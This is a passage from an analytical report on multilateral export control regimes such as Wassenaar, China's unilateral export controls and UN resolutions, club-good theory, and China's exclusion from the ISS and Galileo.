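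On 23 May 2025 all 27 EU member states told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The arrangement had not adopted these commitments, but the Commission treated them as commitments under it and used its ordinary power to update the EU list on 8 September. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

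The Commission did the same a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the second update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with more commitments from member states. The update covers equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip-making, among other things. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

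The process was slow even without Russia. The Commission called for common EU controls on these items in a January 2024 white paper, twenty months before it acted, and every member state had to agree. The consensus rule worked here because the governments shared a purpose.

Some officials and analysts want to run Wassenaar without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". American and EU officials discussed it in January 2024. But members can expel Russia only by consensus, and Russia would block its own removal. The alternative is a new body. *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) quotes Tobin, a former US National Security Council official, calling for regimes that are "smaller, more agile".

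CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* argues that the members of any new regime would first need a shared problem. Wassenaar's founders had one after the Cold War, when they all thought export controls needed reform, although the Europeans wanted fewer controls and the United States wanted to preserve them. SIPRI finds that proposals for alternatives have gained little support so far. The matching national controls may have reduced the need for a new regime, because governments that can already coordinate their controls on quantum computers gain less from founding one.

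### What members lose by going around a veto

Separate controls leave gaps. The Commission has warned that national lists within the EU create an "incoherent patchwork". If one member state controls a chip-testing machine and another does not, a company in the second country can buy the machine from the first and export it from the EU without a licence. The common EU list closes this gap for the items it covers. The problem remains outside the EU, because Wassenaar members such as India, Mexico, South Africa and Russia have made no commitment within the arrangement to control the blocked items.

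The EU has tried to reduce the differences between its members' remaining national lists. In July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of them, which lets each government require licences for items that another has listed, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Governments need not use this power, so the same item may still need a licence in one country but not in another.

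Smaller countries can also lose protection against pressure. In October 2023, without its allies' agreement, the United States extended its controls to two older generations of lithography equipment that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The European Commission concluded that without a common EU position, individual member states were exposed to geopolitical pressure. A list agreed jointly through Wassenaar gave the Dutch government a say in which machines were covered, although it had never protected the Netherlands from American lobbying.

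SIPRI adds that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt the work their members do together, such as evaluating new technologies and sharing information on how to control them. Yet much of this work has continued. Wassenaar's members could not agree to list quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D-printing technology, but they used its meetings to propose and discuss controls that governments later adopted themselves. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states doing this, which suggests that the club was not paralysed.

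Like Russia, the United States, a founding member, is weakening the arrangement. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. American experts know a great deal about many of the technologies on the lists, so their absence can slow technical work almost as much as a hostile member can.

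Admitting rivals can paralyse a consensus club when it tries to control new technology. Since 2022 Russia has kept some of the most important additions off Wassenaar's dual-use list, and the other members' alternatives cover fewer countries. Defenders of broad membership can point out that the old lists still guide licensing in dozens of countries. They can also argue that Russia remains committed to the controls it has already accepted, but this argument is weaker because the commitment is only political and nobody verifies it.

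Some of the blocked proposals also served purposes the regimes never had. Brockmann notes that critics often judge the regimes by goals of geopolitical competition as well as nonproliferation. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, wants export controls to address China's merging of military and civilian technology, and finds existing regimes too narrow for that. A member is unlikely to vote for a policy aimed at itself, so a club meant to hold back a rival defeats its purpose by admitting that rival. Paralysis is less of a danger where all members want to keep a technology from third parties.

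### Whether another rule would work better

None of the four regimes uses weighted voting, in which members' votes are weighted by a measure such as their share of the trade and a large majority can adopt a proposal. Russia could not have blocked the quantum controls alone under such a rule. But the regimes' decisions are not legally binding, so an outvoted government could ignore them. The result would be a longer control list that only some members applied, which is close to what the matching national controls already provide.

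Members would also have to agree on how to weight votes. If votes followed exports of chip-making equipment, a few countries would dominate decisions on it, and other members might hesitate to put their own companies' sales under those countries' control. Consensus produces fewer rules, but every member has accepted each one, which is a considerable advantage when commitments are voluntary.

The Australia Group, which also decides by consensus but does not include Russia, has a better record. In 2022 its members strongly condemned the invasion of Ukraine and added four marine toxins to their control lists, while the MTCR and the NSG, which both include Russia, could not even agree on a public statement. In June 2026 all the Australia Group's participants reaffirmed their commitment to stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Australia Group (2026). The comparison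 is imperfect because these weapons may be an easier subject to agree on. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) suggests that the major powers probably still share some interest in keeping them from spreading. If so, a rival might do less damage in the Australia Group than in Wassenaar.

Excluding a rival is less useful when a club wants to limit what the rival does. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia refused to let a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree to "negotiate" rules on AI weapons. The conference, which also works by consensus, settled for a vaguer promise to "elaborate" an instrument. Other states could write stricter rules without Russia, but these would not bind Russian forces. Export controls, by contrast, can work without Russia's agreement,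 because a buyer cannot get a machine if every country that makes it refuses to sell it to them.

Admitting a rival is a harder decision than either side usually allows, because a member may start blocking decisions long after it joins. Russia had belonged to Wassenaar for about 25 years before its relations with the other members collapsed and the present run of vetoes began. Members considering a candidate therefore have to judge how it might behave after a future crisis, and they cannot expel it later without its consent. They could agree beforehand on a way to suspend a member without its vote, but a candidate like China, which already suspects the regimes of discrimination, would have good reason to refuse those terms.

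## Whether exclusion led China to build a rival regime or its own controls

China has written its own controls and has not founded a rival to any of the regimes. Since 2019 it has passed a series of laws that let it cut foreign companies off from Chinese goods without any other government's agreement. It has also taken its complaints to the UN General Assembly. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China has no seat, have likewise used their national lists to impose new controls that they could not get past Russia.

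### The UN resolutions on peaceful uses

The closest thing China has to a rival regime is a UN General Assembly resolution that it first submitted in October 2021. It was China's first arms control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to China Daily (2021). China and its co-sponsors argued that all states have a right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, and that export controls unduly limit this right for developing countries. The Assembly has now adopted four versions, the latest in early December 2026.

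The first votes were fairly close. The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so about 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members supported it. In 2022 the First Committee, where member states debate disarmament, approved the second version by 88 to 54, with 31 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) calls the 2022 and 2024 majorities "overwhelming", which does not fit the committee vote. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, Xinhua, 2026) reports that after the fourth adoption a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, again spoke of a high vote but gave no figures.

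SIPRI reports that in 2022 China's messaging around the resolution left open the possibility of creating alternatives to the export control regimes. That is the closest China is known to have come to proposing a rival. SIPRI does not quote the wording, and the resolution itself contained no such proposal. The text that the UN General Assembly (2022) adopted did make a demand that the regimes could hardly have met, and the UN General Assembly (2024) dropped it two years later:

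| Subject | 2022 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join control arrangements | They should be "open to participation by all States" | They should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
| Limits on technology that developing countries need for peaceful purposes | No restrictions | No undue restrictions |
| Main complaint | Undue restrictions persist | Undue restrictions are increasing, especially "unilateral coercive measures", and some states try to impose these through the regimes |
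| Next step | More dialogue on possible ways forward | The same, with "guiding principles as appropriate" as one example |

A regime open to every state could not have turned anyone away, including Syria, which sponsored both resolutions. The 2024 wording leaves the regimes free to set their own conditions. It is also more hostile to unilateral sanctions, so the complaint had partly shifted from the clubs to the United States. This may reflect a change in China's view of the regimes, or only an attempt to win votes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its 2024 working paper that it had revised the text in light of other countries' comments. It also wrote that the resolution would not undermine the regimes, and that dialogue at the UN might even improve their legitimacy.

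The resolutions do little of what a regime does. They contain no control list or guidelines for judging licence applications, and they are not binding. Members of a regime agree on what to restrict, whereas supporters of the resolutions want suppliers to restrict less.

They also do not restrict China's own controls. The ministry insisted in the working paper that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods, and neither text defines an "undue" restriction. China could therefore campaign against other countries' export controls while expanding its own. SIPRI observes that many outsiders see this as a contradiction, but that Chinese officials do not, because they present China's controls as a matter of national security.

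### The laws and lists China has written since 2019

Medeiros argued in earlier work that American pressure helped bring about China's restraint on missile exports. *China's New Economic Weapons* (Medeiros and Polk 2025) finds that American pressure also led China to build its means of retaliation. It connects these laws to four events: the American decision to put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Western measures over Hong Kong and Xinjiang in 2020–21, the sanctions on Russia in 2022, and the American controls on advanced chips in October 2022. When Washington listed Huawei, Chinese officials had no legal way to respond in kind. They could raise tariffs, but China sold far more to the United States than it bought, so a tariff war worked against it.

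China has since acquired these instruments:

| Instrument | What it lets Beijing do | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, announced in 2019, with rules from 2020 | Ban a foreign company from trade with China or investment there, fine it and refuse entry to its staff | The US Entity List, with wider penalties |
| Export Control Law, 2020 | Require licences, ban exports to listed foreign buyers and pursue offenders abroad | The US export control system, including the Entity List |
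| Blocking rules, January 2021 | Order Chinese companies not to obey foreign sanctions that reach beyond the sanctioning country | The EU's Blocking Statute |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Seize assets, refuse visas and block transactions, including for relatives and senior managers | US financial sanctions |
| Dual-use regulations, 2024 | Control certain goods made or resold abroad, and put uncooperative buyers on a watch list | The US minimum-content and foreign direct product rules, and the Unverified List |
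| Supply-chain security rules, April 2026 | Use export controls as countermeasures against foreign entities | Loosely, Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows trade restrictions in response to unfair foreign practices |

China was slow to use the Unreliable Entity List. The Ministry of Commerce announced the list two weeks after the Huawei decision but named no company until February 2023, when it listed Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense for selling arms to Taiwan. It fined each company twice the value of its Taiwanese contracts since the list took effect. Neither did business in mainland China, so the ban cost them little. By March 2025 the ministry had made 38 designations, about 95 per cent of them American firms involved in arms sales to Taiwan. SIPRI counts more than 50 designations in 2025 as a whole, compared with four in 2024.

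Two companies listed in February 2025 were different because they had commercial interests in China. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, had removed Xinjiang cotton from its supply chain to comply with an American law on forced labour. The other was Illumina, and China banned imports of its gene-sequencing machines a month later. The ministry listed both companies in response to President Trump's new tariffs, a sign that it no longer reserved the list for disputes over Taiwan.

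SIPRI compares China's Unreliable Entity List with the American Entity List, but Medeiros and Polk compare the American list with the control list under China's export control rules. Their comparison is closer, because those two lists both cut companies off from controlled exports. The Unreliable Entity List can also stop a company from selling to China or investing there.

The 2024 regulations let China control some foreign-made goods, as well as Chinese dual-use items resold abroad. Neither control applies until the ministry specifies the items and destinations.

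China still uses these powers on a smaller scale than the United States. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade economist who sits on a Ministry of Commerce advisory group, compared the two countries in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. In October 2025 China's control list included 82 entities, 74 American and eight Taiwanese, and China had lifted or suspended its measures against 28 of the American entities. The American Entity List included more than 1,100 entities in mainland China.

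Chinese officials also use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which is not an export control, against many of the same companies. China's legislature rushed the law through in June 2021, after the government had sanctioned at least 61 people and ten organisations that year without a clear legal basis. Medeiros and Polk count nine uses from 2021 to 2023, mostly symbolic measures against American individuals and research organisations. In 2024 there were eleven, eight of them against a total of 54 American defence companies. The law also allows Chinese companies to sue firms that comply with foreign sanctions, so a multinational that obeys an American export ban could face a claim for damages in a Chinese court. In early 2025, Medeiros and Polk still described such suits against American companies as a future possibility.

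Beijing can also pressure foreign companies through ordinary regulators. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron. Three months later Intel had to abandon its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor because the Chinese competition authority did not rule by the deadline.

### From gallium to the rare earth rules of October 2025

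China's most powerful controls concern minerals that few other countries process. In July 2023, nine months after the American chip controls, China announced that exporters would need a licence to ship gallium and germanium to any country, and by August 2024 it had added graphite products and antimony. In December 2024 it banned all dual-use exports to American military users and, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, including shipments of Chinese material through third countries.

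The ministry suspended the minerals ban in November 2025 but kept the ban on military users. The minerals ban was due to return on 28 November 2026, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and wind turbines, gave China more leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for several of them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that exports slowed immediately. In mid-May, exports to all countries stopped after Washington issued guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and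 has no clear relevance to national security. In June the two governments agreed to ease these measures.

The truce lasted about three months. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its Entity List or its list of military buyers. Cui estimates that this raised the number of Chinese companies affected from just over 1,100 to many thousands. On 9 October China's Ministry of Commerce published its own rules:

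| Notice | What it controlled | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Nos. 55–58 | Superhard materials, more rare earths, related equipment and raw materials, lithium batteries and synthetic graphite for them | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 61 | Certain foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths or that depend on Chinese rare earth technology | 1 December 2025 |
| No. 62 | Rare earth technology, including transfers to foreigners inside China | Immediately |

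Notice 61 reached furthest. Suppose a German company uses $1 of a listed Chinese rare earth material in a listed component that sells for $1,000. The material makes up 0.1 per cent of the component's value, which meets the notice's threshold, so the company would need a licence from Beijing to sell the component to a customer in South Korea. Under the usual American threshold of 25 per cent, the same component would need $250 of controlled American content before the United States claimed authority over it. The United States uses a 10 per cent threshold in some cases, and since October 2022 any amount of controlled American content has been enough for certain advanced computing goods bound for China.

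The notice also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, and it included an ownership rule like the American one. Medeiros and Polk regard the mineral ban of December 2024 as China's first claim to control trade outside its borders, but Cui considers Notice 61 the first. The earlier ban covered Chinese materials shipped to the United States through another country, while Notice 61 would have governed what foreign factories did with them.

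At the end of October, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a new truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule. Because the truce came before 1 December, the provisions on foreign-made goods never took effect. The April 2025 licensing requirement remained, though at the end of that year China began issuing some exporters general licences, which cover repeated shipments. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade agreement.

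Americans and Chinese disagree about whether the October rules were a proportionate response. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called them an escalation, arguing that an American equivalent would require a licence for every sale worldwide of a chip made with American technology. Cui called the rules reciprocal and pointed out that the United States controls more than 3,000 items and applies its rules abroad to all of them, while China controls just over 900. Doshi is right about the rule itself, which covered every destination and had a very low threshold. Cui's figures show only that the American system as a whole is larger.

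China spent years preparing its rules, but this does not prove that the American ownership rule was only an excuse for them, because a government that expects to retaliate one day also has to write its laws in advance. A senior American official told the Financial Times that the ownership rule must have been an excuse, since nobody could have written such complex rules in two weeks. Cui agrees that China had prepared for years. In October 2019 the Communist Party's leadership called for Chinese laws that would apply abroad, and laws of 2020 and 2023 and regulations of 2024 provided the legal basis for the rules.

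### Japan, Taiwan and artificial intelligence

China's measures against Japan had little to do with export controls. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. On 24 February it put 20 companies on its control list and 20 on its watch list, by SIPRI's count. On 29 June it announced 20 more names for each list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The additions to the control list included Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies and several Mitsubishi companies.

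No one in China or abroad may supply Chinese dual-use goods to a company on the control list. A company on the watch list can still buy them, but its Chinese supplier must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The usual time limits on the ministry's review do not apply, so a delay can work much like a refusal.

CSIS cites public data suggesting that in the first two months of the January ban, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent, and rare earth shipments by 78 per cent. The ban covered only military users, but the falls were so large that civilian buyers probably suffered too.

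The ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and its pursuit of nuclear weapons. This is a nonproliferation rationale, and restricting supplies to a foreign military is a normal use of export controls. But the timing suggests the restrictions were about Taiwan, which was also an issue in a smaller case in Europe. In 2026 China put seven EU entities on its control list over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying Russia.

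The newest proposal concerns technology that China has developed itself. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with permission. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies in artificial intelligence, biomedicine and solar power, and would ban the export of 14 and restrict 26. The AI entries include large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering such exports immediately and must continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

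Under the mineral controls, a company that loses access to Chinese gallium can look for another source, and its government can pay for a new refinery. The draft's restrictions on AI or solar technology would instead slow foreign competitors in fields where China is strong. China had already proposed a similar restriction in January 2025, on the technology behind a common type of lithium battery. Medeiros and Polk thought that proposal might have been as much about keeping a technical lead as about retaliation.

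### Retaliation, modernisation or market power

China's exclusion from the regimes explains little of this directly. The MTCR's members failed to agree on China's application in 2004, and China announced the first of its new instruments fifteen years later. None of the four events that Medeiros and Polk identify was a regime's decision. If resentment at being left out had been the main cause, China would probably have acted soon after 2004, or when India joined the MTCR in 2016.

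Retaliation for American restrictions explains China's controls much better, especially their timing. The Unreliable Entity List followed the Huawei decision by two weeks, and the rare earth rules followed the American ownership rule by ten days. In January 2025 China listed 21 American defence companies in three batches, officially over arms sales to Taiwan, as the outgoing Biden administration was issuing new technology restrictions. The American restrictions did exclude China from technology, but the United States imposed them through its own law, so a Chinese seat in Wassenaar would not have prevented them.

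Svetlicinii and Wen describe something closer to ordinary legal reform, in which China, a large exporter, replaced scattered rules with a single list and divided responsibility more clearly between ministries. SIPRI also sees the reforms since 2020 as, to some extent, the culmination of China's long effort to align its system with the regimes. The 2025 white paper stresses training for exporters, better coordination between agencies and prompt investigation of violations, all of which earlier critics had asked for.

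This explains the form of the Export Control Law and the unified list well, but it cannot explain why China suspends controls as part of a tariff agreement. If gallium exports to the United States threatened Chinese security in December 2024, they presumably still did in November 2025, when China suspended the controls. The same objection applies to Washington, which restricted ethane exports in May 2025 and withdrew the restriction within weeks. CSIS concludes that both governments were using export controls as bargaining chips.

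The third explanation, that China is using its market power, has become more convincing since late 2024. Medeiros and Polk found that China had mostly used its new instruments in proportion to foreign measures, and often against companies with nothing to lose in China. By early 2025, they saw the ministry enforcing new controls immediately, instead of giving about a month's notice as before, and applying them to all countries. They warned that China might be moving from retaliation to controlling supply chains for its own purposes. The measures against Japan fit this warning, since they punished a political statement about Taiwan.

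Licensing also gives Beijing information about foreign buyers. In a 2025 survey, European importers said the ministry asked how they would use the materials and sometimes requested photographs of their production lines. SIPRI notes that China now knows in far more detail which foreign companies rely on its products. Officials could use that knowledge to target later controls more precisely.

Each of the three explanations accounts for part of the record. Legal reform gave China a working export control system. China has used it mostly in response to American restrictions, and has chosen what to withhold based on where it has market power. Market power now explains more of China's behaviour than it did at first, but the pause in the rare earth rules shows that China will still trade its controls for American concessions.

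SIPRI suggests that members could review China's applications to the other regimes, in the hope that China would then step back from controls that go beyond the agreed lists, but this seems doubtful. The United States helped to found all four regimes and still built the system that China has copied, so membership evidently does not prevent unilateral controls. China was also in the Nuclear Suppliers Group the whole time it was building its own system. A Chinese seat could still give other members a regular occasion to ask for the technical reasons behind a new Chinese control, which SIPRI says China often fails to provide.

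### Why China has founded no rival club

A preference for the existing regimes may be one reason China has not built a rival, but it better explains why China has not tried to destroy them. China takes an active part in the NSG, bases much of its control list on the regimes' lists, and told other governments in 2024 that it wanted to strengthen the regimes' authority. But SIPRI also finds that China's interest in joining the other three declined after its bids stalled. China values the regimes' technical work and can use it without being a member.

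The absence of a rival Chinese regime is also weak evidence that China is loyal to the existing ones, because American proposals to replace Wassenaar have not produced a new regime either, even among governments with far more reason to trust one another.

China would also have trouble finding members for a rival regime. The obvious candidates are the co-sponsors of its UN resolution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 27 sponsors in 2021, including China, and the UN's record of the 2024 draft lists 28. Twenty countries appear on both lists, among them Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Few of the sponsors apart from China and Russia export much advanced technology, so a regime made up of them would have little to control. Russia already has a seat and a veto in three of the four existing regimes.

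The sponsors' aims are another obstacle. Most countries that vote for the resolution buy technology and want fewer restrictions on it. A Chinese-led regime would require them to accept new restrictions, and they might well first ask China to relax its own. China's mineral licences apply to all countries, including those that support it at the UN. The coalition China has gathered around a complaint would probably not survive an attempt to write a common control list.

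The most persuasive answer is that China can more easily get what it wants from such a club by acting alone. Suppliers form a control regime largely because a buyer refused by one of them can go to another. China has what SIPRI calls a de facto monopoly on several critical minerals, so its refusal alone is often enough to stop a buyer from getting them. When a foreign company might resell Chinese goods, China can claim authority over that company directly, as the United States does, without persuading the company's government to join a regime.

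Acting alone is also faster than acting through a club. Wassenaar takes an average of three years to agree on a new or revised control, according to CSIS. China issued the October 2025 rules ten days after the American measure that provoked them, and suspended them about a month later in return for concessions. A consensus-based club would have had to approve both steps, and a partner could have demanded something for its vote.

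This answer holds only for goods that China dominates, and it would weaken if other countries built their own refineries. China would then need the new suppliers to refuse the same customers, and the same need led Western governments to found their regimes. China has also had no reason to work with others to withhold technologies in which other countries lead, such as the most advanced chip-making machines, because it has none to withhold. A group of states that wanted such machines would have to develop them together, and a common control list would help little with that.

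## Why clubs that restrain exports and clubs that pool capability affect outsiders differently

States that develop a technology together can keep it from everyone else. A country outside a joint satellite network, for example, must do without the network, pay the members to use it or build its own. Members of an export control regime cannot withhold a technology from a country that already has it. China was selling reactors and missiles before it approached the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the MTCR, and could have kept selling them as an outsider.

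This difference may explain why China has founded no rival export control regime but has built its own space station and navigation satellites. However, China began work on both before anyone had shut it out of the corresponding Western project, which weakens this explanation.

### Buchanan's theory of clubs

Economists in the 1950s mostly divided goods into private and public. A sandwich is a private good because only one person can eat it. National defence is a public good because it protects everyone in an area, whether or not they pay. James Buchanan's "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965) dealt with the many goods in between. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, defines a club good as one that many people can use at once and that the group paying for it can keep others from using.

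The usual example is a swimming pool. *Clubs and Externalities* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains that the members must decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit, and that each decision depends on the other. Suppose a pool costs $100,000 a year to run and 100 members pay $1,000 each (the figures are invented). One more member would cut everyone's bill by about $10. The existing members gain from admitting that person if each of them values avoiding the extra crowding at less than $10. Once the crowding outweighs the saving, they do better to stop admitting people.

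A club of states that pools capability faces a similar choice. Swimmers do not mind if other people learn to swim, but governments that develop a technology partly to gain an advantage over a rival lose that advantage if they share the technology with it. They may therefore refuse the rival however much it offers to pay.

An export control regime mainly benefits its members by reducing the number of states with nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and it cannot keep outsiders from sharing that benefit. China benefited from other suppliers' restraint before it joined the NSG, and would have continued to benefit if it had stayed out. In Buchanan's terms, this is closer to a public good than a club good. An outsider can free-ride on the other suppliers' restraint while selling whatever it likes. Members have good reason to want an active exporter to join, since its sales can undo their own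 refusals. The benefits they can reserve for one another are smaller, such as a vote and notices of refused licences.

Buchanan thought free riding depended on group size. According to Marciano, he expected people in small groups to adjust their behaviour to one another and often cooperate, and people in large groups to assume their own choices would make no difference. The NSG has 48 members, but only a handful of countries can export a complete power reactor. Those few know that their choices affect one another, which makes restraint easier to arrange than the size of the membership suggests.

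Real clubs can mix the two types. The MTCR resembled a pooling club to the extent that its members reserved space cooperation for one another, although in practice the United States controlled most access to it.

### Why states join clubs they dislike

In Buchanan's theory, people join a club because they expect it to make them better off. Lloyd Gruber, an American political scientist, argues in *Ruling the World* that states also join arrangements that leave them worse off than before. He attributes this to "go-it-alone power". Some states would gain from a joint arrangement even if others refused to take part, so they can proceed without the others. Once they do, the others can no longer keep the earlier situation, which they preferred. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, describes this power as the capacity to remove the status quo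 from the set of feasible alternatives.

Suppose a country's trade is worth 10 points before its neighbours form a trade bloc. If it stays outside the bloc, investors move to its neighbours and the value falls to 4. If it joins, the value falls only to 6. The country joins, although it would have stopped the bloc from forming if it could. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) argues that the North American Free Trade Agreement worked like this for Mexico and Canada. Nobody coerced their governments, but they joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" because they feared falling behind if their neighbours went ahead without them.

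Members of a restraint regime have little power to harm a country that exports the same goods. When Western governments refuse to sell missiles, a Chinese missile company loses nothing and may gain customers. A pooling club, however, can harm outsiders simply by succeeding. If most of the world's international calls pass through one satellite network, a country outside it may have to accept worse service or higher prices.

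In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions even when balance-of-power concerns should lead them to resist, but he disagrees with Gruber's explanation of why such resistance has declined. The losers in Gruber's main cases join the club, and Mexico could hardly have built a substitute for the American market. The Soviet Union and China could sometimes build a rival project instead.

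### Joining, staying out or building a rival

A simple comparison shows when each option is attractive. It measures everything against staying out, which therefore scores zero.

| Option | Value compared with staying out |
|---|---|
| Join | A + V − F |
| Stay out | 0 |
| Build a rival | rA + W − B |

- A is access: how much better off a member is than an outsider because of what the club shares. A club that harms outsiders, as in Gruber's theory, has a larger A.
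- V is voice: the value of a vote, and of information and standing.
- F is the exports a member must forgo, plus any other freedom it gives up.
- r is the fraction of A that the outsider could reproduce on its own or with partners.
- W is the value of controlling its own project.
- B is the cost of building.

The first two columns below describe an imaginary nuclear supplier, before and after the club agrees to exempt its existing contracts. The third describes an imaginary country that is strong in AI and faces a club developing a more advanced system. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

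| | Supplier, contracts at risk | Supplier, contracts exempt | AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Voice (V) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Forgone exports and freedom (F) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Value of joining** | **−1** | **1** | **35** |
| Fraction it can reproduce (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Control of its own project (W) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Building cost (B) | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| **Value of building** | **−4** | **−4** | **13** |

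The supplier's choice between joining and staying out is close. It stays out while joining would mean losing existing contracts and joins once the club exempts them, much as China stayed out of the NSG in 1995 and joined in 2004. If the members refuse to admit it, it loses only one point. It never makes sense for the supplier to build a rival club, because a second restraint regime would give it almost nothing it lacks.

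Exclusion matters far more to the AI power. It would gain 35 points from joining. If the members refuse it, its best option is to build on its own, which would gain it 13 points and leave it 22 points worse off than a member. A weaker country that could reproduce only a fifth of the access would score −7 by building, so it would not build.

The AI power might not join even if it is offered membership. The members might demand that it close its own laboratories or accept intrusive inspections. If these conditions raised F by more than 22 points, it would do better to refuse and build.

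A country can also join a shared programme while building its own. In the example, a member that already has access would normally lose by building a rival project, because control is worth 5 points and building costs 20. But the project would save it a further 28 points if the other members later expelled it, so building is worthwhile if the country puts the chance of expulsion above about 54 per cent. If it has already spent 12 of the 20 points, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. A country that has started its own programme therefore has a strong reason to continue after joining a shared one.

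### The space station and Tiangong

Many people regard China's Tiangong space station as a response to the country's exclusion from the International Space Station (ISS). In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from using government funds for bilateral cooperation with China without special authorisation. China launched its first small space laboratory, Tiangong-1, that September. It launched the core module of the present station in April 2021 and added the other two modules in 2022.

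But the Chinese government approved its human spaceflight programme in September 1992, with a space station as the last of three stages. That was more than five years before 15 governments signed the agreement on the ISS, in January 1998. China approved construction of its station in 2010, the year before Congress passed its law, so the law caused neither decision.

China wanted to take part in the ISS. In 2004, the year after China first put an astronaut in orbit, Zaborsky described a place on the $95 billion, 16-nation station as a possible bargaining chip in talks on missile exports. American officials' public reason for leaving China out was that its technology was "not mature". Zaborsky suspected that the real reason was the military side of China's space programme, since some experts thought its crewed spacecraft could be used for reconnaissance. A Chinese vice-minister said in 2007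 that China hoped to become a partner, but no invitation came.

The partners treated Russia differently. They invited it in 1993, when it had rockets that could carry crews and years of experience running its own station, Mir. They have kept working with it on the station since its invasion of Ukraine, because each side depends on equipment that the other operates. China had much less to offer the partners in 2004, when it had flown one astronaut for under a day. A country's capacity can therefore affect whether others invite it to join, as well as whether it can manage without them.

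China also obtained some of the members' technology despite being excluded. In the mid-1990s, after Russia had agreed to join the ISS, it sold China spacecraft technology and trained two Chinese astronauts near Moscow. A pooling club can keep a technology from outsiders only if every member refuses to sell it on its own.

The refusal probably influenced how China used its station. In 2018 China and the UN's space office invited all UN member states to propose experiments for it, and in 2019 they chose nine projects involving 17 countries. China might have been less interested in running a station open to foreign researchers if it had been an ISS partner.

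### Galileo and BeiDou

China's part in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, is a better test, because China had a seat and then lost it. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in October 2003, and China promised to contribute €200 million. A year later it joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that managed the system's development. The EU wanted money and access to the Chinese market, while China wanted technology, contracts for its companies and a system that the US military did not control.

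The partnership soon shrank. China had no access to Galileo's encrypted government service, which Europeans wanted to keep for themselves. The Joint Undertaking closed at the end of 2006, and China had no seat in the EU authority that replaced it. In 2007 the EU decided to pay for the satellites from its own budget after a plan to share the cost with private companies failed. After that, Chinese companies had little prospect of winning major contracts.

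In November 2006 China announced that it would offer a free navigation service from its own system, BeiDou, and the following April it launched the first satellite of a new series. China planned to use frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal, which led to a long dispute with the EU. BeiDou has offered global service since 2020.

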